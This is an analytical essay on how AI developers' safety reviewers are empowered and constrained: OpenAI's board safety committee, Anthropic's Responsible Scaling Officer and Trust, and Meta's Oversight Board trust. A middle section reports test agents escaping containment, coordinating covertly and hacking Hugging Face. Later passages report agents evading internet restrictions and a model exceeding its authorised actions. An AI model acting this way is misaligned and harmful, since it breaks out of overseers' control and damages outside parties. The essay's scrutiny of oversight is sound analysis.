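The memorandum contains no specific rule on who appoints, dismisses or pays the committee's members. Because the committee is part of the Foundation's board, that board presumably appoints and removes them. The board also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On paper, then, the Foundation has authority over the company's executives.

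Nearly the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's board. When Not For Private Gain published its critique in September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board. Altman sits on both. He has only one vote, but his fellow company directors can probably use their seats on the Foundation's board to choose the members of the committee that reviews his launches.

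The committee's members have weak protection against removal. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but does not guarantee him a fixed term or limit the grounds for replacing him. Replacing a member might not count as a change to the committee's authority, so the duty to warn the Attorney General may not apply. The Foundation could leave the committee's written powers intact and fill it with people less inclined to use them. An attorney general would probably notice the departure of a chair named in the agreement, which gives Kolter some informal protection, but the other members have less.

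Pay is harder to assess. Kolter has a university career, so he probably depends less on OpenAI than a full-time employee would. The Foundation's finances may matter more than the members' fees. *Not For Private Gain* puts the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. A long delay to an important model could reduce the value of that stake, leaving the Foundation less money for grants to medical research and other causes. The mission-only rule is supposed to stop directors from considering that risk in safety decisions, but they will still know about it.

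Three paragraphs of the memorandum are meant to make the overlap between the boards less harmful. Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, or have an interest that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides whether a director has such an interest. In July 2026 OpenAI added the heads of two financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain objects that both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers. The head of a customer isn't necessarily a lenient director, since a bank has its own reasons to want a safe product, but the bank may also want the product soon.

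Paragraph 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties. The training may help a director recognise a conflict of interest, but it cannot remove the conflict. The chief compliance officer, who gives the training with outside lawyers, works for the company that the Foundation is supposed to control.

Paragraph 14 limits the overlap by requiring that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's version requires at least two such directors, including the chair. Both deadlines fell in late October 2026.

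In September 2026 OpenAI made an appointment that may meet the deadlines set by Delaware and California. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee, but does not say whether he also joined the company's board. If he did not, OpenAI met Delaware's deadline with several weeks to spare. California's wording is less clear, because "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. A regulator is unlikely to insist on that reading if the result is one more independent director. Still, without confirmation that Christiano sits on only one board, we cannot conclude that OpenAI met either deadline.

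Christiano helped develop a central method for training chatbots while he worked at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later founded a research centre on AI safety. On joining the board, he wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near future, and that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI chose someone who had publicly said that its current course was too dangerous, whereas Rick Smith's argument about Axon suggested that a company would fill a board that had real power with people who were unlikely to use it. The choice counts against the most cynical view of the committee, although OpenAI made it while under heavy criticism for its safety record, and Christiano is one member among several.

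### The Safety Advisory Group and the first decision

The committee reviews a release late in the process, long after employees have tested the model under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. According to Not For Private Gain, the Safety Advisory Group, which sits within management, decides which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

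Under the framework's April 2025 version, a proposed launch passes from the testers to the group, which has an advisory role. Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates then makes the first decision on whether to launch, and Kolter's board committee can review that decision.

This order suits part-time directors, who could not run the tests themselves, and lets the committee concentrate on the few launches that matter most. But by the time a launch reaches the committee, the chief executive has usually decided that he wants it. Customers may be waiting, and staff may have worked towards a date for months. The committee must then decide whether to reverse a decision, which is harder than helping to make one. An advisory group that reports to management may also soften its findings before the committee sees them.

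A simple remedy would be for the group to send its findings to the committee and the chief executive at the same time. If the two later received different accounts of the same tests, the committee would know which questions to ask.

OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it does not include the committee's agreed power to stop a model that passes the thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version because it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the older framework also covers models that the company uses internally. OpenAI can face state penalties for breaking the newer framework. If employees give that framework priority as a result, internal testing could get less attention than releases.

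### Two delays and no pushback

For the committee's first year and a half, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had ever stopped anything. In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

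Kolter had to be more open in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its members had asked for information or data before their final review, and the wait had delayed the model. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. *Not For Private Gain* quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging, which carries some weight because the group is otherwise critical of OpenAI.

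The informal delays may be more informative than the two formal ones. They suggest that OpenAI does not release a model while the committee is waiting for an answer. At a company where silence counts as approval, an executive could let the deadline pass without answering. Getting the data it asks for also strengthens the committee's real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

Kolter had reasons to present the committee favourably, since he chairs it and OpenAI was a defendant in the trial. But he testified under oath about events that other people at the company could contradict, so it is reasonable to believe that the two formal delays took place. It is much less clear how much they cost OpenAI, because his published testimony does not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted.

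Executives would have little reason to object to a delay of a few days on a minor model, so they would accept it whether the committee is strong or weak. Their acceptance would therefore be little evidence of what they would do if a launch were worth far more to them.

Some invented numbers make the point more exact. Imagine a strong committee, to which executives defer even when a refusal is expensive, and a weak committee, to which they defer only when a refusal is cheap. Suppose that a cheap refusal meets no pushback 95% of the time at the strong committee and 90% of the time at the weak one. The chance that two in a row meet none is then

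strong: 0.95² ≈ 0.90

weak: 0.90² = 0.81.

An observer who initially thought OpenAI's committee was equally likely to be strong or weak should now put the chance that it is strong at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.81), or about 53%, so the two delays have barely changed the estimate. Suppose instead that the committee refuses a launch the executives badly want, and that they would accept the refusal 80% of the time if the committee is strong and 10% of the time if it is weak. Their acceptance would raise the estimate from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

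The real delays may have been expensive, which would make the evidence stronger than this example suggests. The absence of pushback could also be a good sign, since executives have no reason to fight a committee that they know has the last word. But a committee that requested only delays it expected executives to accept would have the same record.

### A committee without visible staff

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Encode later helped write Not For Private Gain's critique, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it still had no chief executive of its own.

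The critics are not neutral, since they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public and OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin during the Musk litigation. Their finding is also limited to public information. OpenAI has not published the agreement under which the company supports the Foundation, so employees could be working for the committee without outsiders knowing.

But testimony from OpenAI's side points the same way. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research. He indicated that it did not and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He said the company was the part of OpenAI that did research and ensured safety. The Foundation need not duplicate the company's laboratories, but a committee that reviews those laboratories needs someone who can check their work.

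One day a week on the committee is a generous guess for a member with another full-time job. At that rate, the five members, counting Christiano, together do the work of one full-time person. They have to cover every major release, the company's security and the growing number of incidents in which models escape their limits. Even an expert like Kolter will mostly have to rely on summaries by the people whose work he is reviewing.

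Under Paragraph 13, the Foundation's board can demand staff for the committee and makes the final decision on whether the demand is reasonable. If the committee lacks staff, it is therefore hard to blame the executives alone. Either the board thinks the committee has enough help, or it has not wanted to press the company. The second possibility should be taken seriously because almost all of the board's members also sit on the company's board.

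### Who decided to keep testing before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is relevant to the committee because OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests before it happened.

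According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that agents that should have been isolated were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity with the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

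The public account of the 27 June decision names no executive, and it attributes the 7 July restart only to the company. The advice came from staff dealing with what must have looked like a technical fault. Nobody may have asked a reviewer, so there may have been no worried reviewer for a senior manager to overrule.

Not For Private Gain says it is unclear whether the committee had any role in these decisions or had been told about the earlier escapes. According to the committee's published duties, its briefings concern the safety evaluations of *major releases*, so it may not have been consulted or told, though this is weak evidence.

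The attack happened during an evaluation, before there was a release to brief the committee about. A power over releases can't prevent harm that a model does while employees are still testing it. The approval right in paragraph 9 might cover such tests, but that depends on the unpublished contract.

OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. Board committees normally do this, and no other body inside OpenAI is better placed to do it. But the investigation should cover what the committee itself knew and when, and if its members received the warnings and did nothing, they have an interest in the findings. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by 11 September, according to Сизов, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

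### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta, who had accepted OpenAI's promises in 2025, was investigating the company a year later. His office served a subpoena at the start of October 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, his office sued both the company and the Foundation, to which the committee belongs.

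The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks.

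The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, an attorney general with legal powers struggled to get the facts from OpenAI, and the committee's part-time directors might have struggled too. The comparison is imperfect, because a company has legal reasons to be guarded with a prosecutor that don't apply to its own directors.

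OpenAI disputes the accusation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In a statement to the Associated Press, he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

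The state asks for court-ordered changes, financial penalties and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It bases its case on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance and does not claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 memorandum. A judge could therefore find against OpenAI without deciding whether the committee had the information and independence the company had promised. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could still produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that this would depend on the two sides not settling first.

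### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a bigger sacrifice in the second half of 2026 than briefly delaying one model. In August it paused some training and testing of Astra, its next flagship model, as the model approached the framework's "critical" level for hacking ability. It announced further safeguards and steps to slow its training on 18 August, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI then classed Astra as critical without first updating the framework to specify safeguards for such a model, a step envisaged in the framework. OpenAI released Astra in early September. According to Сизов, the committee has the final decision on releases, so it presumably approved this one or chose not to stop it.

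Later that month, OpenAI paused most other tool-use work on its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

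It is not publicly established who decided to shelve the model. If the committee refused the release and executives who wanted it gave way, this would be the best evidence so far that the veto works. If Altman or his delegate made the decision after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, the model may never have reached the committee. That would be good evidence that OpenAI's executives can give up a launch, but it wouldn't show what happens when the committee wants to stop one and the executives want to go ahead.

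Even if the committee had refused a release, it would have done so at an unusually favourable time. OpenAI was already under investigation in California, another escape by one of its models would have been very expensive, and outsiders were more likely than usual to learn of an override. A harder test of the committee's power would be a quiet year, with no recent accident and a competitor about to release a better model. Under the memorandum, the company must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, but it does not have to disclose which releases the committee has refused.

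## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two reviewers share the work that OpenAI gives to one committee. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether a model is safe enough to release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who are independent of management and have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors and mostly has to act through them.

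### How the officer decides on a release

The officer's authority comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules on dangerous capabilities. The first version came out in September 2023, according to Anthropic (2026), and the company has revised it several times since. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* paired capability thresholds with safeguards. For example, a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon needed stricter protections against misuse and theft, called the ASL-3 standard.

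Under that text, employees tested a new model and wrote a report on whether it had crossed a threshold. The report went to the chief executive and the officer, who made the final judgment and settled any questions about deployment. Before releasing the model, they had to send the board of directors and the Trust their decision, the report and any feedback on it. If the model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

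Directors and trustees were therefore supposed to see the evidence before a launch, but the policy set no minimum time for them to read it and did not require their approval for a release. Executives could have complied by sending a long report the evening before a launch.

The chief executive and the officer made the decision jointly, and the policy had no rule for a disagreement between them. Both probably had to agree, so the officer could block a release alone. But the officer had much less protection than someone with that power needs. The 2025 text described the officer's duties at length but did not limit who could dismiss the officer or on what grounds, and it had no rules on the officer's pay. If the two disagreed, the chief executive could presumably seek to replace the officer.

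Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, which gave the officer one source of information that did not depend on other executives.

### A co-founder as reviewer

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven founders, took over the post in October 2024 from another founder, Sam McCandlish. As chief science officer, he also guides the company's long-term research and helps oversee the development of its main models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). He therefore reviews the release of models he helps develop.

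This gives Kaplan an advantage over OpenAI's committee, which relies on briefings from company leaders. He can read the test results himself and question the people who ran the tests, so in Aghion and Tirole's model he has a high chance of establishing the facts. But when he refuses a release, he has to tell his own colleagues that the work he oversees isn't ready, and the delay may hold up his next project.

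He also has a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each before listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Kaplan held about 242 million shares, including some stock options, at the end of September. At the offer price, they are worth about $20 billion. If another founder has since become the officer, the amount is nearly the same, because each of the seven founders holds between 241 million and 245 million shares.

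Losing a salary would matter little to such a reviewer, so a threat of dismissal has less force than against an ordinary employee. A fall in the share price matters more: if a refusal cut the price by 1%, Kaplan's holding would lose about $200 million. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust Amid Profitability* notes that the founders have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, but he would still bear about $40 million of the loss himself.

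Shares can also make a reviewer more careful, because an accident would reduce their value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay costs 1% of the share price and an accident would halve it. A reviewer who cares only about the value of his shares refuses when the chance of an accident is above 2%, since

0.02 × 50% = 1%.

The share price cannot fall by more than 100%, however many people an accident harms. If an accident might kill thousands, most people would want a reviewer to refuse the launch even when the chance of that accident is well below 2%. Kaplan may care about much more than his shares. Founders also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, so he has little reason to approve a launch just to raise the price briefly.

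### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

Under the 2025 text, the chief executive and the officer proposed changes to the policy, so the two people who applied the standard could also propose to relax it. The board had to approve any change, after consulting the Trust.

The most important revision to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Anthropic followed its procedure, the Responsible Scaling Officer was one of the two people who proposed the change.

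The case for the change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* is that a company that stops alone does little for safety while less careful competitors continue, and that some of the strongest safeguards require collective action. The first point is hard to dismiss, because if one of five closely matched companies pauses, the field slows very little, and that company may lose customers and influence over the other four.

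But in a close race hardly anyone has a significant lead, so Anthropic will rarely have to pause, and it judges its own lead. The safety argument also suits the business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails at this. He also thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but on his reading it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

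Version 3.0 keeps the officer's part in the decision but makes a refusal harder to defend. Under the old pledge, an officer who wanted to stop a release could argue that the company's published rule required it. Now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise even though competitors will continue.

Version 3.0 also strengthened some of the oversight. Anthropic now writes Risk Reports, which explain its reasons for going ahead and cover both overall risk and *marginal* risk, the risk that its model adds to what competitors' models already create. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust must approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk. Under the 2025 text, they only received the documents.

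Marginal risk deserves the extra attention because every company can use it to excuse its next release. Suppose existing models together create a 10% chance of some catastrophe and a new one would add half a percentage point. The new model's developer can truthfully call its contribution small. If ten developers reason the same way, the chance rises to 15%, though none will appear reckless in its own report.

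The weak point is how the extra step gets triggered. The executives who approve a release also explain why they approved it, so they can avoid the step by justifying the release on overall risk alone. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo at OpenAI was also about whether a review was needed. At Anthropic, a trustee who reads the Risk Report could at least challenge the executives' explanation.

Version 3.0 took effect, dropping the pledge to pause, seven weeks before directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board. They gained that majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston has noted. The Trust's directors might have supported the change anyway, but they could not have stopped it without at least one other vote.

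OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes its committee's authority. Anthropic's board could remove the pledge to pause without approval from anyone outside the company, though it had to consult the trustees.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document), reports that the trustees have since elected their own successors and that each serves a one-year term. An executive therefore has no ordinary way to dismiss a trustee. However, because the terms are short, a trustee who annoys the others may soon be replaced, and loops notes that the trust agreement could contain further rules on selection.

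The trustees hold no shares for their own benefit. The Trust has one share of a special class, Class T. The trustees cannot sell it, and it pays no dividends. Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested. They could receive a fixed fee and still fit that description, and the fee would not fall if they delayed a launch.

By October 2026 the trustees included Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who comes from global health; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined that month, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The Trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks.

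The trustees are independent people with reputations to protect, and losing one over a safety dispute would embarrass Anthropic. It is less clear that they are qualified to judge whether a test of a new model was good enough. In thezvi's view, the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". It once had an AI safety specialist, Paul Christiano, whom TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* listed as a trustee in late 2023. He now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

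Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with two pages of commentary from the Trust, which gives the trustees a place to speak in public. The company publishes the report, and only once a year, which is too slow for a dispute about a particular launch. But investors could hardly miss a critical comment there, or a sudden absence of any comment.

### The fourth director

The Class T share allows the Trust to elect and remove directors but gives the trustees no direct power over employees. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found in 2026 that the prospectus does not give it that power either. If the trustees want to replace Amodei, they need directors who will do it.

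After Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026, the Trust had chosen four of the board's seven directors, but it lost that majority in May when one of them, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned. According to loops, the Trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, so for about five months the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The certificate of incorporation gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. On an ordinary question about a release, Amodei and the two other shareholder directors could have outvoted the Trust's three.

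The trustees caused the delay themselves, and they may just have wanted to choose carefully before the company went public. But their majority disappeared after only a few weeks, without anyone needing to overrule them.

The public listing has made the fourth seat more complicated. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, describes the directors whom the Trust elects as a majority of the board, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four of seven. According to HeadTopics, however, the Trust elects only three directly. It nominates the fourth, who cannot take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which HeadTopics says the founders will probably control. thezvi also describes one of the four seats as harder for the Trust to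 fill.

The shareholders elect the other three directors. The founders can decide those elections if they vote together, because a company they own holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share, so Kaplan helps elect directors who may have to judge his decisions as officer.

The founders can therefore count on three directors and the Trust on three, and the two sides have to agree on the seventh. The founders may accept a director who is prepared to refuse them something, as OpenAI's board did with Christiano. But they would be unlikely to accept someone who had already said in public that Anthropic should stop a particular model. If the two sides fail to agree and the seat stays empty, the board could split three to three again. Amodei might no longer break the tie, because loops expected the company to amend its certificate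 again before the listing.

Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder or group. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board. The exemption allows an executive to help choose the director whose vote the Trust most needs.

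### Who can overrule the Trust

Somebody has to be able to correct trustees who choose their own successors and answer to no voters. Otherwise, five people who lost interest in the mission or badly misunderstood it could control most of the board of one of the world's largest companies for years. But any group that can correct the trustees can also punish them for a good decision.

Before the listing, critics worried mainly about investors. AI Lab Watch, a project that examined AI companies' safety practices, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a research paper that supported Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a power of termination.

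The certificate did not contain such a power. According to loops, it allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if both the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock agreed. He inferred that the trust agreement, which was not public at the time, contained the means to dissolve the Trust.

The prospectus shifted the likely source of danger to the founders and employees, who on thezvi's reading can together overrule the Trust. The employees vote through a new class of stock, Class E, which gives holders no financial stake and can be voted only on special matters. Its votes go almost entirely to employees who have pledged shares to charity, in proportion to their pledges.

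This arrangement protects the Trust from outside investors better than the old one did. Pension funds that dislike a costly delay cannot abolish the Trust. But the Trust exists to restrain the company's leaders, and those leaders now appear to have half of what they need to overrule it, though they would still have to win over the staff.

OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that staff can be decisive even without a formal vote, since its employees needed only to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would also have votes. Those who have pledged the most to charity may care more than their colleagues about the company's mission. But the charities will have more to spend if the share price rises, so these employees can also have a sincere reason to dislike an expensive delay.

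A trustee can at least try to persuade employees before a dispute, and many of them joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution.

The Class F share will expire once most of the founders have left, and the Class E votes will expire with it, making the Trust much stronger. But the company expects to have built far more powerful systems by then, so the change may come too late for the decisions that most worry the Trust's supporters.

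### How long an objection would take

Suppose a trustee reads the report on a new model and thinks the tests missed a serious danger. The Trust can block the release fastest if the executives have relied on marginal risk, because the release then needs the Trust's approval. The trustee has to persuade enough of the other four trustees, which might take an afternoon, and the Trust can then withhold approval.

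In other cases the trustees can advise against the release, but the executives can go ahead anyway. The trustees would then approach the directors. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust had elected Narasimhan, and loops concludes by elimination that it had also elected Liddell, so the two would probably listen. The trustees would still need two more directors for a majority of a full board, and at least one of them would not be the Trust's own direct choice. A board can meet by video within a day if its members are alarmed, but a week or two is more realistic if they want to study the evidence first.

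The directors may also disagree with the trustees. They do not work for the Trust, and they have their own legal duties. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must weigh stockholders' financial interests even in safety decisions, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do. An Anthropic director who votes to release a model because a delay would cost billions is therefore acting in line with these duties, provided that the director has also weighed the danger.

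If the directors refuse to act, the Trust can remove and replace the ones it elects directly. Removing them without replacing them makes things worse, because each empty seat is a lost vote. The Trust would need candidates willing to join the board during a public dispute. Kreps's seat had been empty for about five months when loops wrote, and in that time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and other models. The Trust could move much faster if it kept a few candidates ready, but it still could not replace the director whose seat also depends on the nominating committee, and that director may have the deciding vote.

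A trustee's objection can therefore take from a day to several months to have an effect, and a launch may be only days away. A decision made after the launch would still have some value, because Anthropic runs its models on servers and can withdraw them. But by then customers would have built products on the new model, so the directors would have to break promises to them as well as give up future sales.

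The Trust gets more time in a few cases. According to loops, Anthropic has to notify it before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A similar notice period for releases, even two weeks, would help the trustees more than another board seat if the seat took months to fill.

Commercial pressure will probably grow now that Anthropic is public. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. If a delay causes Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose funding as well as sales.

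Still, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to meet nearly two years of payments at that level. Executives could not easily claim that delaying one model by a few months would ruin the company. The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, NDTV Profit notes. Lawyers put such warnings into a prospectus to prevent lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what the executives intend. But it gives directors who vote for a delay a good answer to shareholders who complain.

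The listing also helps dissenting directors, because a listed American company generally has to disclose within four business days that a director has resigned over a disagreement about how it operates. In the worked example of an override, this requirement raises q, the chance that the public finds out. The rule doesn't cover trustees, and it probably wouldn't apply if a Responsible Scaling Officer gave up that role but remained chief science officer.

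## Meta's Oversight Board, and the independent board DeepMind sought from Google

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created a trust to fund its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that since 2020 has heard appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Unlike Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors but does not fund reviewers, Meta's trust has no role in choosing directors. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking Google for a more ambitious separation, but Google refused.

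### How the money reaches the reviewers

In an ordinary trust, a trustee looks after a giver's money for beneficiaries who are entitled to it. Facebook, as Meta was then called, instead used a Delaware law that lets a trust serve a purpose, as Business Law Today (2019) explained. Its trust exists to fund and protect independent review of what people post online.

Meta pays its contributions to a corporate trustee, a trust company owned by the bank Brown Brothers Harriman. Unless Meta agrees otherwise, the trustee must keep the money in a fund that invests in safe US government debt. The trust owns a limited liability company, which signs contracts with the board's members, employs its staff and pays them all. Several individual trustees manage that company and, with the board's co-chairs, approve its budget each year.

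Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in July 2022. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) describes the second sum as a three-year commitment, which averages $50 million a year. Accounts of the 2024 round differ. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, a Reuters story, reports at least $30 million a year for three years. The Oversight Board's annual report (2026) mentions a single contribution of $30 million to keep it running through 2027. Both could be right if the $30 million was a first instalment. In May 2026 Meta added $13 million to cover the board's work through 2028.

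Meta cannot take back the money it has paid into the Oversight Board's trust, because the trust agreement, reproduced in the board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), makes the trust irrevocable. For tax reasons, the agreement lets Meta swap the trust's assets for others of equal value, but the corporate trustee decides whether the values match. If the trustees conclude that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression, so Meta would recover nothing by forcing the board to close.

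However, the agreement doesn't oblige Meta to pay for the board's future work. The corporate trustee can recommend more funding, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) contain a promise to fund the trust for at least six years, but if those years ran from 2019, the promise had expired by the time Meta began its cuts.

The protection therefore lasts only as long as the trust's money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trust holds $60 million and the board spends $20 million a year. Its members could displease Meta for three years and still be paid. In the third year they would still be legally independent, but everyone on the staff would know that Meta decides whether to fund a fourth. A larger balance or a smaller staff would make the money last longer, though a smaller staff would also review fewer cases.

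### Who can remove a member

In 2019, people who commented on Facebook's plans worried that the company would keep the power to dismiss board members. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) says the final charter gave that power to the trust in response. Trustees may remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for a content decision. Members therefore have better protection from removal than the public documents give Kolter at OpenAI or the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic.

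Meta helped choose the Oversight Board's first members. Now the board votes on candidates, and the individual trustees appoint or reject those who win a majority. Members serve three-year terms, up to a total of nine years. The bylaws make renewal automatic for anyone who has fulfilled their contract, so in principle nobody can get rid of a stubborn member by letting a term expire.

Removing a member requires the agreement of both the company's individual managers and the individual trustees. The individual trustees automatically serve as the individual managers, so the same people give both approvals. The role of co-chair has less protection, because the managers can demote a co-chair to ordinary member without breaching the code.

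Meta influences the board through the trustees, whom it appoints. After a trustee's first two years, and again around the end of each later three-year term, Meta can tell the trustee to resign without giving a reason. Between those dates, Meta can remove a trustee if anyone has formally accused them of serious misconduct in a complaint to the police, even without a charge or conviction. Trustees may not interfere in rulings, but they control the budget and make the final decision on new members. They are paid $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation since 2019, and a trustee who wants another term has a reason to avoid appointing people who would anger Meta.

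Even so, most executives can punish their reviewers much more directly. To punish a member for a ruling, a Meta executive would have to replace several trustees over several years, and the new trustees would then need evidence that the member had breached the code. Cutting the next contribution would be far easier, though it would punish every member at once.

### Binding rulings on posts, advice on policy

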